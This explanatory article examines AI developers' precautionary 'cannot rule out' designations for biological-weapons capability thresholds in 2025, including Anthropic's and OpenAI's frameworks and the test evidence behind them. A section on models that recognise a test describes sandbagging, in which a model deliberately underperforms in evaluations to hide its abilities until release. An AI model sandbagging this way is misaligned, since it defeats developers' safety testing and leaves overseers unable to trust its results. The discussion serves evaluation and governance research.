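# Precautionary "cannot rule out" designations under AI developers' safety frameworks

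## Capability thresholds, safeguards and claims that a model has crossed a threshold

A precautionary designation is a decision by an AI developer to treat a model as though it had reached a dangerous level of ability, without having determined that it has. The developer releases the model under the stronger safeguards that such an ability would call for. Anthropic made such a decision about weapons-related abilities when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. OpenAI did the same on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for users, and on 7 August 2025 with GPT-5.

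Both companies were applying their own safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie stated model capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), or RSP, which had taken effect eight days earlier; the first version dates from September 2023. The other two releases fell under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April. Sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to set thresholds for severe risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks guided by more than 100 experts, twelve companies published or updated frameworks during 2025. These frameworks remain mostly voluntary. Anthropic has revised its policy five times since version 2.2, and the latest text, *Responsible Scaling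 Policy* (2026), still describes it as a "voluntary framework".

### From a described ability to a safeguard

In a safety framework, the developer describes a level of ability that would make a model dangerous, called a capability threshold. The developer commits to testing for that ability and names the safeguards that must be in place if a model has it.

Developers could have defined their thresholds by compute or risk instead of capability, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the three options. A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, places stricter duties on general-purpose models above 10²⁵ calculations. A risk threshold caps the likelihood of a given harm. US aviation regulators, for example, set a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would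 prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. Compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Risk is what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. Capability is a better guide to danger than compute and easier to assess than risk, so Koessler and colleagues advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. But a capability threshold is a description in words, so somebody has to judge whether a set of test scores meets it.

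Anthropic's staff ordinarily begin by checking whether a new model is "notably more capable" than the last one they tested in full, meaning that it has a fourfold gain in effective compute (a measure that combines training computation with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated refinements. If it is, they map the ways an attacker might misuse it, run tests, try to draw out its full capabilities, and forecast how far further training might raise the results. The findings go into a Capability Report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the model is sufficiently far below every threshold to stay under the company's baseline, the ASL-2 (AI Safety Level 2) Standard. A model over the weapons threshold needs the ASL-3 Standard, which sets deployment requirements against misuse and security requirements against theft of the model's weights,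 the numbers that make up a trained model.

OpenAI begins with automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal body that can find the threshold crossed, find it not crossed, or ask for deeper study. SAG makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. The framework has two threshold levels, High and Critical. High capability means a significant increase in existing routes to severe harm, and it requires safeguards before release. Critical capability means an unprecedented kind of threat, and it requires safeguards during development.

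### The two biology thresholds

Anthropic calls its threshold CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the main text of its policy, Anthropic defines the threshold as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to "create/obtain and deploy" such weapons, and gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example of such a background. In an appendix, it specifies a comparison between what would-be attackers could achieve with full access to the model and what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming they have funding and up to a year but no initial specialised expertise.

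The appendix and the main text do not quite match. The appendix covers help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon, so serious assistance with any one stage would seem to be enough, while the main text can be read as requiring help with every stage. Whoever applies the threshold has to decide which reading to use.

OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry is similar to this one. A model meets it if it can give "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Assistance is "counterfactual" if novices could not have had it with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The threshold does not cover nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI uses biological tests as the indicator for chemistry too, because biological threats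 are potentially more severe.

Both definitions depend on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other available resources. Both count only the other resources that were available at a past date, so a developer cannot argue that its model adds nothing because rival chatbots already offer the same help. Anthropic explains that it wants to see how much risk the current generations of models are creating. It concedes in a footnote that the comparison is hard to make in practice. Neither company puts a number on "significantly" or "meaningful".

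### What developers can test

The most direct test of uplift would be to ask beginners to make a weapon, some with the model and some without, but nobody can do that. Even a partial version may breach national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and publishing the results could help an attacker, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Developers instead use proxy evaluations, which are safe tests whose scores stand in for the dangerous ability. A proxy may be a written exam on laboratory faults, or a trial in which volunteers culture harmless bacteria or synthesise a medicine.

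People can always dispute how much a proxy score proves. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. This is strong evidence about the model's knowledge, but the threshold concerns what a beginner could do with the model's help, and the study leaves open whether a beginner using o3 could obtain the materials and carry out months of failure-prone bench work.

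Developers run such tests on a helpful-only model, a version that is trained not to refuse and is never released to the public, so that the scores reflect what the model can do without safeguards. Anthropic's reason is that testers should assume attackers may steal the weights or get around the refusals. OpenAI also calls for testing a version with a negligible rate of safety refusals.

Jailbreaking means getting around a released model's refusals. The form that matters most for biology is the universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that reliably gets past a system's safeguards across many harmful requests. Anthropic argues in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that making a weapon is long, skilled work with frequent failures, so an attacker would need to return to the model repeatedly and would gain little from one leaked answer. The company is most concerned about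 techniques that yield detailed, accurate information on most questions in a field.

### What a crossing claim has to prove

A crossing claim is an allegation that a released model was over a capability threshold but lacked the safeguards required there. Outsiders can often establish that the safeguards were missing, at least on paper, because developers announce which standard a release falls under. Whether the model had the capability is harder for them to establish.

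University biosecurity researchers would have difficulty showing that a model sold under baseline safeguards meets CBRN-3. They would have access to just the public version, so a poor score might show only that the model was trained to refuse. A jailbreak might remove the refusals, but Anthropic found in adversarial testing that some jailbreaks also make a model much less capable. The researchers would also need volunteers with basic scientific training, a comparison group limited to what was online in 2023, a lot of time, and a proxy for the real task. If the volunteers with the model did better, the researchers would still have to show that the difference was "significant" in the policy's sense. Anthropic keeps a list of the specific weapons capabilities that would prompt stronger measures, but it considers the list sensitive and plans to share it only with bodies such as government AI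 safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

The developer would still decide whether its model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI describes this decision as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and much of that evidence is internal. A sound outside study would be one more piece of evidence for the developer to weigh. Bengio and colleagues report that no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's decisions about acceptable risk before release. Anthropic commits to commissioning an outside review about once a year, but the review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether it reached the right answer.

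Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full account of which steps a model helps with would be useful to people who want to cause harm. Both companies still publish summaries of their results, though OpenAI reserves the right to redact them to protect safety or intellectual property. Both also bring in external testers for some models, and employees can report suspected violations internally. A well-supported claim that a model has crossed a threshold would most likely have to come from one of these testers or employees.

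Allegations based on published text are far easier to make because they don't require access to the model. When Claude Opus 4 came out, a freelance journalist argued in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* that the company might have abandoned an early promise about ASL-4, the next level up. Readers could check this by comparing versions of the policy. The changelog in version 2.2 records that in March 2025 Anthropic decided not to keep a commitment to define each level's tests one level ahead. The journalist later added a note that a marked-up document on the company's site covered the changes.

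### Found below, found above, treated as above

Testing can leave a model with one of three statuses. The developer may rule the model out by showing with enough confidence that it is below the threshold. Anthropic did this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predecessor of Claude Opus 4, and released it under ASL-2. The developer may instead rule the model in by showing with enough confidence that it is above the threshold. The third option is to treat the model as above the threshold without having determined whether it is. All three biology cases of 2025 received this third status, and neither company claimed to have ruled any of the models in.

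| Release | Date | Threshold | What the developer had established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | CBRN-3 | Need for ASL-3 not determined, and not ruled out |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | High, biological and chemical | No "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold |
| GPT-5 (its "thinking" model) | 7 August 2025 | High, biological and chemical | No "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold |

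Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 required ASL-3 protections, and OpenAI said it had "chosen to take a precautionary approach" with ChatGPT agent. At release, the framework calls for the same class of safeguards whether the developer has found that a model is above the threshold or is only treating it as if it were. In the precautionary case, however, the developer has asserted very little about the model. The designation can apply to a model that is almost certainly below the threshold or to one that is almost certainly above it, and readers cannot tell which from the label alone.

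The practice extended beyond two companies. Bengio and colleagues report, as one of the year's notable developments, that multiple developers released models with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons. Their third example is Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which triggered an "early warning alert" for chemical and biological risk and led the company to add mitigations. That case is a little different because the alert is triggered when a test score reaches a set level, which is a definite result even when the underlying ability remains uncertain. Because the account draws on the companies' own publications, it is good evidence of what developers announced but weaker evidence of how close any of the models were to a threshold.

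Three claims about precautionary designation need testing against what the companies did. One is that it pre-empts allegations that a developer broke its framework. If the ASL-3 or High safeguards are already in place, proving that the model crossed the threshold no longer shows a breach. A critic would have to argue that the safeguards are inadequate or point to another model released without them.

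Precautionary designations may also make thresholds less informative. Outsiders could once have taken an ASL-3 or High label as a sign that a developer had found a dangerous ability. If companies apply the label whenever they are unsure, it may reflect the limits of the tests more than the abilities of the model.

The remaining claim is that a company could take credit for caution by making a precautionary designation while choosing for itself which safeguards meet the standard. The same company also writes the threshold, runs the tests and decides the model's status.

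## What the rules say when tests cannot settle whether a threshold is crossed

When tests leave a model's status open, Anthropic's policy requires staff to treat the model as over a threshold unless they can show it is comfortably below. OpenAI's framework has no rule for this situation, so the company's leadership decides case by case. The companies' 2025 designations look similar from outside, but Anthropic had little choice about the standard Claude Opus 4 needed at release, whereas OpenAI chose to treat its two models as High.

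### Anthropic's burden of proof

To keep a model on ASL-2 under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic's staff must argue that it is "sufficiently far" below every threshold. A lack of test results showing otherwise is not enough. They need a compelling case that they have mapped the most likely and most serious threats and omitted none that carries substantial risk. Their tests must give "strong evidence" that the model lacks the necessary skills, and they must check that a low score reflects the model's ability and not a fault in the test. They must also show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources cannot get sufficiently useful results from the model.

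Staff must also judge whether the model is unlikely to reach a threshold without "surprising advances" in widely accessible techniques for improving a model after training. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it allows for later improvements because someone might steal the model in the months after testing, or alter it through the company's fine-tuning products, which let customers train a model further.

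If staff cannot make the case, Anthropic "will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It must then implement the ASL-3 safeguards and run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model does not need ASL-4. An inconclusive result therefore has the same consequences as a positive one. In another footnote, Anthropic anticipates a possible "substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk.

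Anthropic's later summary of these commitments does not quite match them. It says the company may deploy a model if the model is sufficiently far below the thresholds for ASL-2 to be appropriate. It may also deploy a model whose capabilities "have surpassed" a threshold if the ASL-3 safeguards are in place and the company has confirmed that the model is sufficiently far from the next thresholds up. Read literally, the summary would prevent Anthropic from deploying a model of unknown status, which fits neither description. Anthropic is unlikely to have meant this, since the "act as though" rule would then have little purpose. The policy's glossary supports this reading, because it defines ASL-3 as the safeguards required when a model "cannot be certified" as suitable for ASL-2. The mismatch looks like loose drafting. The Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive resolves unintentional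 ambiguities of this kind.

The condition about the next thresholds up matters more. When Anthropic treats a model as over one threshold, it still has to rule out the next one. For weapons, that is CBRN-4, which means substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme that already has expert teams. This requires much greater ability, so it is easier to show that a model falls short. But Anthropic can move a model up a level only if the standard for that level is finished. In May 2025 it had not yet specified the ASL-4 safeguards that it expected CBRN-4 to require, so it would have had no standard for releasing a model if it could not rule out CBRN-4.

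### Did the policy require ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, or allow it?

When Anthropic announced the ASL-3 protections, it described the step as both an obligation and a choice. It wrote that it is "required" to apply a higher standard if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. It also wrote that it had "proactively decided" to use ASL-3, and that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution".

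The two statements are compatible if they concern different decisions. Anthropic could choose whether to keep testing Claude Opus 4 before releasing it. More testing might have produced a convincing case for ASL-2, but the company decided not to wait for one. Without that case, its own policy did not allow it to release the model under ASL-2.

Anthropic deserves some credit for having the protections ready, because without them it would have had to delay the model or find interim measures that gave the same assurance. It deserves less credit for applying them, since releasing the model under ASL-2 without the required case would have broken the policy.

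The two descriptions also suggest different conditions for removing or adjusting the ASL-3 protections. In the announcement, Anthropic says that it may do so if it concludes that Claude Opus 4 "has not surpassed" the threshold. The main text of the policy is stricter, because it requires two executives to judge that the model is "sufficiently far" below the threshold, which a model just short of it hardly is. But the policy is not consistent on this point. In a footnote to the ASL-2 rule, Anthropic considers a model that is "just barely below the threshold" and allows the Responsible Scaling Officer to limit further training until ASL-3 is ready, which implies that such a model could stay on ASL-2 in the meantime.

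### OpenAI's missing option

OpenAI's list of outcomes for its Safety Advisory Group (crossed, not crossed or deeper research) does not include treating a model as High without a finding. The list opens with "These can include", so OpenAI did not break its framework by doing this, but no rule required it either.

The closest thing to such a rule is in the section on safeguards. If a system "appears likely" to cross a threshold, staff start work on safeguards even without a formal determination. This is weaker than a precautionary designation for two reasons. It does not cover a model that does not appear likely to cross the threshold, even if the developer cannot rule out that it does. It also requires the company only to start work on safeguards, not to have them in place at release.

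Other parts of the framework favor caution but do not settle the matter. OpenAI treats the abilities found in any single attempt to draw them out as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model, and it commits to allowing for that uncertainty. It applies the whole process to any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks it has not already addressed, but it does not say what happens if the chance is still plausible when the process ends. The advisory group may conclude that a model lacks High capability if the automated tests stayed under their preset scores. If the scores were higher but the other evidence is thin, neither that conclusion nor its opposite fits well. The remaining listed option is deeper research, such as a laboratory study or an outside assessment. A precautionary designation lets OpenAI release the model without waiting for the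 results.

When OpenAI treats a model as High, it accepts the High safeguard requirements for a model that may not have reached the threshold. If it had released ChatGPT agent without those safeguards, a critic who could show only that OpenAI was unsure would have struggled to name the rule it had broken. OpenAI will have the same discretion the next time it is unsure whether a model has reached the threshold. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the advisory group, whose members the leadership appoints. The board can reverse the decision.

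Outsiders can therefore predict little from the text. Stelling, Murray and colleagues found the same problem across the industry in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest. Stelling and colleagues concluded that vague commitments make it difficult to predict a company's decisions or determine whether it has kept its word. The scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

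### Why a high score settles so little

A developer can remain unsure whether its model is over a threshold even after the model does well on a dangerous-capability test. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that before testing the developer puts the chance that it is over at 30%. The developer then runs a proxy test that models over the threshold pass 95% of the time and models below it pass 60% of the time.

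Of 1,000 models in this position, 300 would be over the threshold, and 285 of those would pass. Of the 700 below the threshold, 420 would pass. Of the 705 models that pass, 285 would therefore be over the threshold, so a pass raises the developer's estimate only from 30% to about 40%. Of the 295 that fail, just 15 would be over, so a fail lowers the estimate to about 5%.

A pass is weak evidence that a model is over the threshold because 420 models below the threshold also passed. If models below the threshold passed only 10% of the time, 70 would pass, and a pass would raise the estimate to 80%. The table shows the results for three versions of the test, each with a starting estimate of 30% and a 95% pass rate for models over the threshold.

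| Pass rate of models below the threshold | Chance of being over after a pass | Chance of being over after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2% |
| 60% | 40% | 5% |
| 90% | 31% | 18% |

To rule a model in, a developer needs a test that models below the threshold usually fail, and to rule one out, it needs a test that models over the threshold rarely fail. A test is saturated when capable models on either side of the threshold already score close to the maximum. A saturated test can't help to rule a model in, because a pass proves very little, but a fail can still help to rule one out. As the last row shows, though, once 90% of the models below the threshold pass, a fail is rare and much less reassuring, because models over the threshold that happened to fail make up a larger share of the failures.

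Developers build their tests this way partly on purpose. Anthropic describes its evaluations as early warnings, which should trigger before a model reaches a dangerous capability. Many models below the threshold will therefore pass, so a pass cannot show that a model has crossed it. Only a harder test could do that. Suppose a model has passed the test in the middle row and then takes an independent test that only 10% of models below the threshold pass. A second pass would raise the estimate from 40% to 87%, and a fail would lower it to 4%. OpenAI's deeper research is meant to serve as this harder test. But real tests are seldom independent. If two written exams on laboratory methods both miss the same practical obstacles, passing the second raises the estimate by less than in this example.

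### How unlikely a crossing has to be

Neither company names a probability at which safeguards are required, but a simple comparison of expected losses gives one. Let *p* be the chance that the model is over the threshold. Let *C* be the burden of applying safeguards to a model that did not need them, including the engineering work and the legitimate biology questions that the safeguards block. Let *L* be the harm that the safeguards prevent if the model is over the threshold, minus the burden they impose.

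A developer that applies safeguards risks wasting *C*, with probability 1 − *p*. A developer that leaves them out risks losing *L*, with probability *p*. Safeguards are worth applying when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If the averted loss is 50 times the cost of needless safeguards (*C* = 1, *L* = 50), the cut-off is 1/51, or about 2%. These values are also invented, but a ratio of 50 is hardly extreme for a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

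With a 2% cut-off, the model in the example needs safeguards whether it passes or fails the test, because even a fail leaves a 5% chance that it has crossed the threshold. A fail on the sharpest of the three tests still leaves the chance slightly over 2%. The developer would need something like a second, independent fail on the original test, which would lower the estimate from 5% to 0.7%. This is a good argument for Anthropic's rule, because when the possible harm is very large, the developer should have to show that a crossing is improbable, and one reassuring result may not be enough. The low cut-off also explains how the same designation can cover a model with a 3% chance of having crossed the threshold and one with a 90% chance.

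The cut-off depends almost entirely on the ratio of *L* to *C*. It rises to 20% if *L* is only four times *C* and falls to 0.1% if *L* is a thousand times *C*. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either quantity for biological weapons. Koessler and colleagues point out that anyone who sets an acceptable level of risk has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how far to count the cost of safeguards, and how to treat uncertainty about both. They advise against basing a strict rule on risk estimates alone. The formula is more useful for checking what a decision implies about *L* and *C*. A developer that leaves out safeguards at a 10% chance of crossing the threshold is acting as if the loss they would avert were at most nine times their cost.

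Two things could move a company away from the right cut-off. The first is that it bears most of *C* itself, in engineering and annoyed customers, while the public would bear most of *L*. If the company counts only its own share, it will require too much evidence before it acts. This supports Koessler and colleagues' view that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. The second is the reuse of safeguards, which pushes the cut-off the other way. Once a company has built a set of safeguards, applying them to the next model costs much less, and OpenAI expects to reuse many of its safeguards across releases. This lowers *C* and therefore the cut-off, so precautionary designations should become more common after the first one even if the tests do not change.

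### Building the doubt into the threshold

A developer can also allow for uncertainty before it sees any results by deciding to act at a lower level of measured ability than the one it fears. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires this of companies that voluntarily sign it to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories define measurable risk tiers in terms of capability and must include a safety margin when they judge whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin must account for improvements in the model after testing, tests that failed to draw out its full ability, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that attackers may get around.

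Suppose, again with invented numbers, that experts think a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, and that past tests have understated models' eventual ability by up to 15 points. With a 15-point margin, safeguards are required at 65. A model that scores 70 needs them, and the company does not have to say whether the model is over the threshold. Because the company fixes the margin before seeing the score, it has less room to reach the answer that suits its release schedule than it would with a precautionary designation, which it makes after the results are in.

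The burden of proof under the European Commission's code resembles the one in Anthropic's policy. Signatories may proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable, so failing to reach a conclusion is a reason to stop or add safeguards. They must give the EU's AI Office details of their margins and describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold. But the code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", and each company proposes and justifies its own.

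Anthropic's original policy included a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. Anthropic dropped it in October 2024, leaving only the phrase "sufficiently far", because it considered the science of evaluations too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. Stelling and colleagues, by contrast, hold that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. Anthropic is probably right that any particular figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could check a figure announced in advance, which they cannot do with "sufficiently far".

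Like a safety margin, an early-warning level, such as the one behind Google DeepMind's alert for Gemini, is set below the dangerous level. A safety margin makes safeguards due at that lower level, whereas an early-warning level may only trigger further testing or preparation. This gives the developer time but leaves open whether the model has crossed the threshold. Unless the developer has also decided what to do if the further testing is inconclusive, it faces the same problem again a few weeks later.

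METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has suggested a presumption instead. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the EU code, and does not necessarily represent METR's ideal. Under the template's biology tier, the developer presumes that a model has crossed the threshold if it performs about as well on proxy tests as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Later evidence, such as a laboratory study with human participants, could overturn the presumption. This rule is easy to apply and leaves little room for argument about an inconclusive result. Its weakness is that the three reference models were themselves precautionary cases. If all three were well below the threshold, developers would keep presuming that similar models had crossed it until a study showed otherwise.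 METR also cautions that benchmark scores do not map clearly onto a capacity for real-world harm.

### Models that recognise a test

A developer can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold only if a low test score means low ability. It may not if the model can tell that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. OpenAI calls this sandbagging, which it defines as an ability and propensity to respond to evaluations in a way that "significantly diverges" from performance under real conditions. In one of METR's example risk scenarios, a model similarly underperforms in testing to hide what it can do until after release. Developers should plan for these possibilities, though neither document reports a model that hid a biological capability in this way.

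Sandbagging would mostly undermine attempts to rule a model out, because a model can hide a skill but cannot easily fake one it lacks, unless the answers were in its training data or it found a way to cheat. If one in five models over the threshold recognised the test in the middle row of the table and deliberately failed it, the share of models over the threshold that pass would fall from 95% to 76%. Of the original 1,000 models, 72 over the threshold would fail instead of 15, while the number under it that fail would stay at 280. The chance that a failing model is over the threshold would rise from 5% to 20%. Repeating the test would help less than usual, because a model that recognised the first version might well recognise the next.

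Testing a helpful-only model does not solve the problem of sandbagging, because a model that never refuses can still deliberately answer poorly. If sandbagging becomes an issue, OpenAI plans either to find a way to draw out the hidden ability or to use a "conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored had it tried. Using an upper bound makes it harder to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, since a suspected sandbagger could score poorly and still have an upper bound above it. Anthropic's policy would place such a model under ASL-3 by default, while at OpenAI the leadership would have to decide.

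## The evidence behind the three biology designations of 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI published many of the test results behind their designations, and the results were mixed for all three models. Claude Opus 4 did much better than its predecessor on several tests, and on one of them it passed Anthropic's threshold for ruling a model in. ChatGPT agent was slightly better than OpenAI's earlier models, mainly on tasks where searching the web helps. GPT-5 was about as capable in biology as o3, which OpenAI had released in April 2025 without treating it as High.

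### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports the results for Claude Opus 4. It also covers Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that the company released at the same time under ASL-2. Anthropic tested several versions of each model during training, including helpful-only ones, and the executives who chose the standard saw the highest score any version reached. Most of the published figures come from the final models, so they may be lower than the scores the executives saw.

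Nearly all the published evidence is about biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests and relied on analysis by government institutes in Britain and the United States. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which ran the tests and shared only high-level results. Anthropic says it worries most about biology because a virus can spread far beyond its first target and because cheaper laboratory supplies may have removed some of the practical obstacles that used to protect people.

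The test closest to the threshold's wording was a planning trial. Anthropic recruited groups of eight to ten people through two contracting firms and gave them up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans against a detailed rubric. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI developers, listed only this human uplift trial.

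Average scores were 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% for the group with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic measures uplift as the ratio of a group's score to the control group's, which gives 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in an earlier round was 1.53. Every participant, with or without a model, made at least one error that Deloitte counted as a critical failure.

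In its threat analysis, Anthropic had classed uplift of 2.8 or less as acceptable and uplift of 5 or more as enough to create significant additional risk. The result for Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close" that the company could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

That was a reasonable reading with groups this small. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 points for both the control group's average and the Opus 4 group's. If those margins are 95% confidence intervals, a rough calculation puts the true ratio between 1.4 and 4.4. If they are standard deviations, the range is about 1.8 to 3.6. Both ranges extend well past 2.8. For Sonnet 4 the corresponding ranges are 0.9 to 3.0 and 1.2 to 2.5, so if the wider range is right, the trial could not quite rule out a ratio above 2.8 there either.

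The trial had little chance of showing that a model was dangerous. Because the control group scored 25%, perfect plans from the other groups would have scored 4 times as high, below the ratio of 5 that Anthropic considered dangerous. Anthropic also listed an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the two scores, the trial could not have met that criterion either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. The levels came from an analysis of real-world risk, and Anthropic applied similar ones to the trial to be conservative, although it considers written plans a much weaker proxy. It says it is not sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world.

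The virus-acquisition tasks produced the most worrying scores. Anthropic developed two of them with Deloitte, the biosecurity group SecureBio and Signature Science, which specialises in national security work in the life sciences. Each of the two combined computer-based design with writing laboratory protocols. A score below 50% rules a model out, a score above 80% rules it in, and anything in between calls for more testing.

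| Test | Anthropic's levels | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.8× or less acceptable, 5× or more dangerous | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Virus-acquisition task 1 | Under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Virus-acquisition task 2 | Under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions on biological weapons | Concerning if the model beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

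Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task, which is above the level Anthropic published for ruling a model in. Anthropic concluded only that the scores on the two tasks increased its "level of concern", and it still described the model's status as undetermined. There are some grounds for that restraint. The model had five attempts, and a beginner might not know which of five answers to trust. Most of the improvement over earlier models also came from the design work, not the laboratory protocols.

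Other tests gave less cause for concern. On the weapons questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them. Anthropic considers these hand-graded scores unreliable, however. No model completed a task that involved getting a design past the checks gene-synthesis companies run on orders. Opus 4 matched or beat human scientists on three of four sets of multiple-choice questions about laboratory work and fell well short on the fourth, which required reading figures.

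Opus 4 also beat the average expert score of 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions with images. Anthropic learned little from this because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already done the same, and it now regards the test as saturated. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an outside analysis, treats the test as an exception to the general saturation of public multiple-choice benchmarks in the field. Both descriptions can be true because leading models in 2025 scored around 40%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, but a pass mark set at the experts' average no longer distinguishes between them.

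Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days trying to get Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 to help with weapons development. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process. Sonnet 4 had improved in places, but not enough to increase the harm. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers from succeeding. Several of Anthropic's outside testers said Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried. These are expert opinions that outsiders can't check against the transcripts, but they cover long, realistic conversations, which written exams don't test.

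### Why Claude Sonnet 4 stayed on ASL-2

Anthropic's case for Sonnet 4 rested mainly on comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had already judged to be below the threshold. The two models provided similar uplift, and Deloitte's staff found them similar and both clearly weaker than Opus 4. Sonnet 4 was therefore probably below the threshold too.

The case for keeping Sonnet 4 on ASL-2 was weaker than Anthropic presented it. When the company activated ASL-3, it wrote that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach" the levels of concern. Yet Sonnet 4 scored above the 50% rule-out level on both virus-acquisition tasks, where Anthropic's own rule calls for more evaluation. Anthropic noted that the scores were below the rule-in level, but that alone is not enough to keep a model on ASL-2. The planning trial also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic said was probably less capable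 than the released one. The company planned further tests and did not expect them to change the outcome.

Sonnet 4 may well have been safe to release under ASL-2, but Anthropic interpreted its levels flexibly for both models. The test results informed its decisions but didn't determine them. Anthropic treated an acceptable trial result as too close to the limit for one model and an intermediate task score as good enough for the other.

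### Ruling out the next level up

Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, and it was confident of this. A bioengineering and biosecurity expert spent two days exploring weapon design with helpful-only versions of the model and found it about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models scored clearly below the rule-out level on four of six computational biology tasks. On the other two, many answers scored above the lower of the two levels Anthropic uses, though some of those scores came from looking up published results.

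Anthropic also asked the models unusual questions about engineering harmless organisms. Opus 4 averaged 0.45, compared with 0.41 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Anthropic had counted only the best of 30 attempts at each question, Opus 4 would have scored 0.81. The company preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which answer was right. This choice is sensible but less cautious than allowing five attempts, as the company did on the virus-acquisition tasks. Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence because comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a slow approach to a threshold.

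### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's evidence for ChatGPT agent was weaker than Anthropic's for Opus 4. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the helpful-only version did no better than earlier models on 350 unpublished virology questions. All the models, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%, so the test could not distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

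ChatGPT agent had the highest score of any model on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. OpenAI had rewritten the test's 108 multiple-choice questions to require written answers and given them to 19 scientists with doctorates. The median scientist scored 42%, and ChatGPT agent scored less. OpenAI had earlier reported 43% for o3 with web browsing, just above the scientists' median, but that figure fell after OpenAI did more to stop models from finding the answers online. Models that can browse are difficult to test because they may look up answers they could not have worked out.

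SecureBio's staff found that ChatGPT agent performed at "roughly the o3-level" on tasks that gain little from gathering and comparing sources, and better on tasks that gain more. On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, to see whether ChatGPT agent could do better. With only ten questions, a system no better than o3, with a 15% chance on each, would still get four or more right about 5% of the time.

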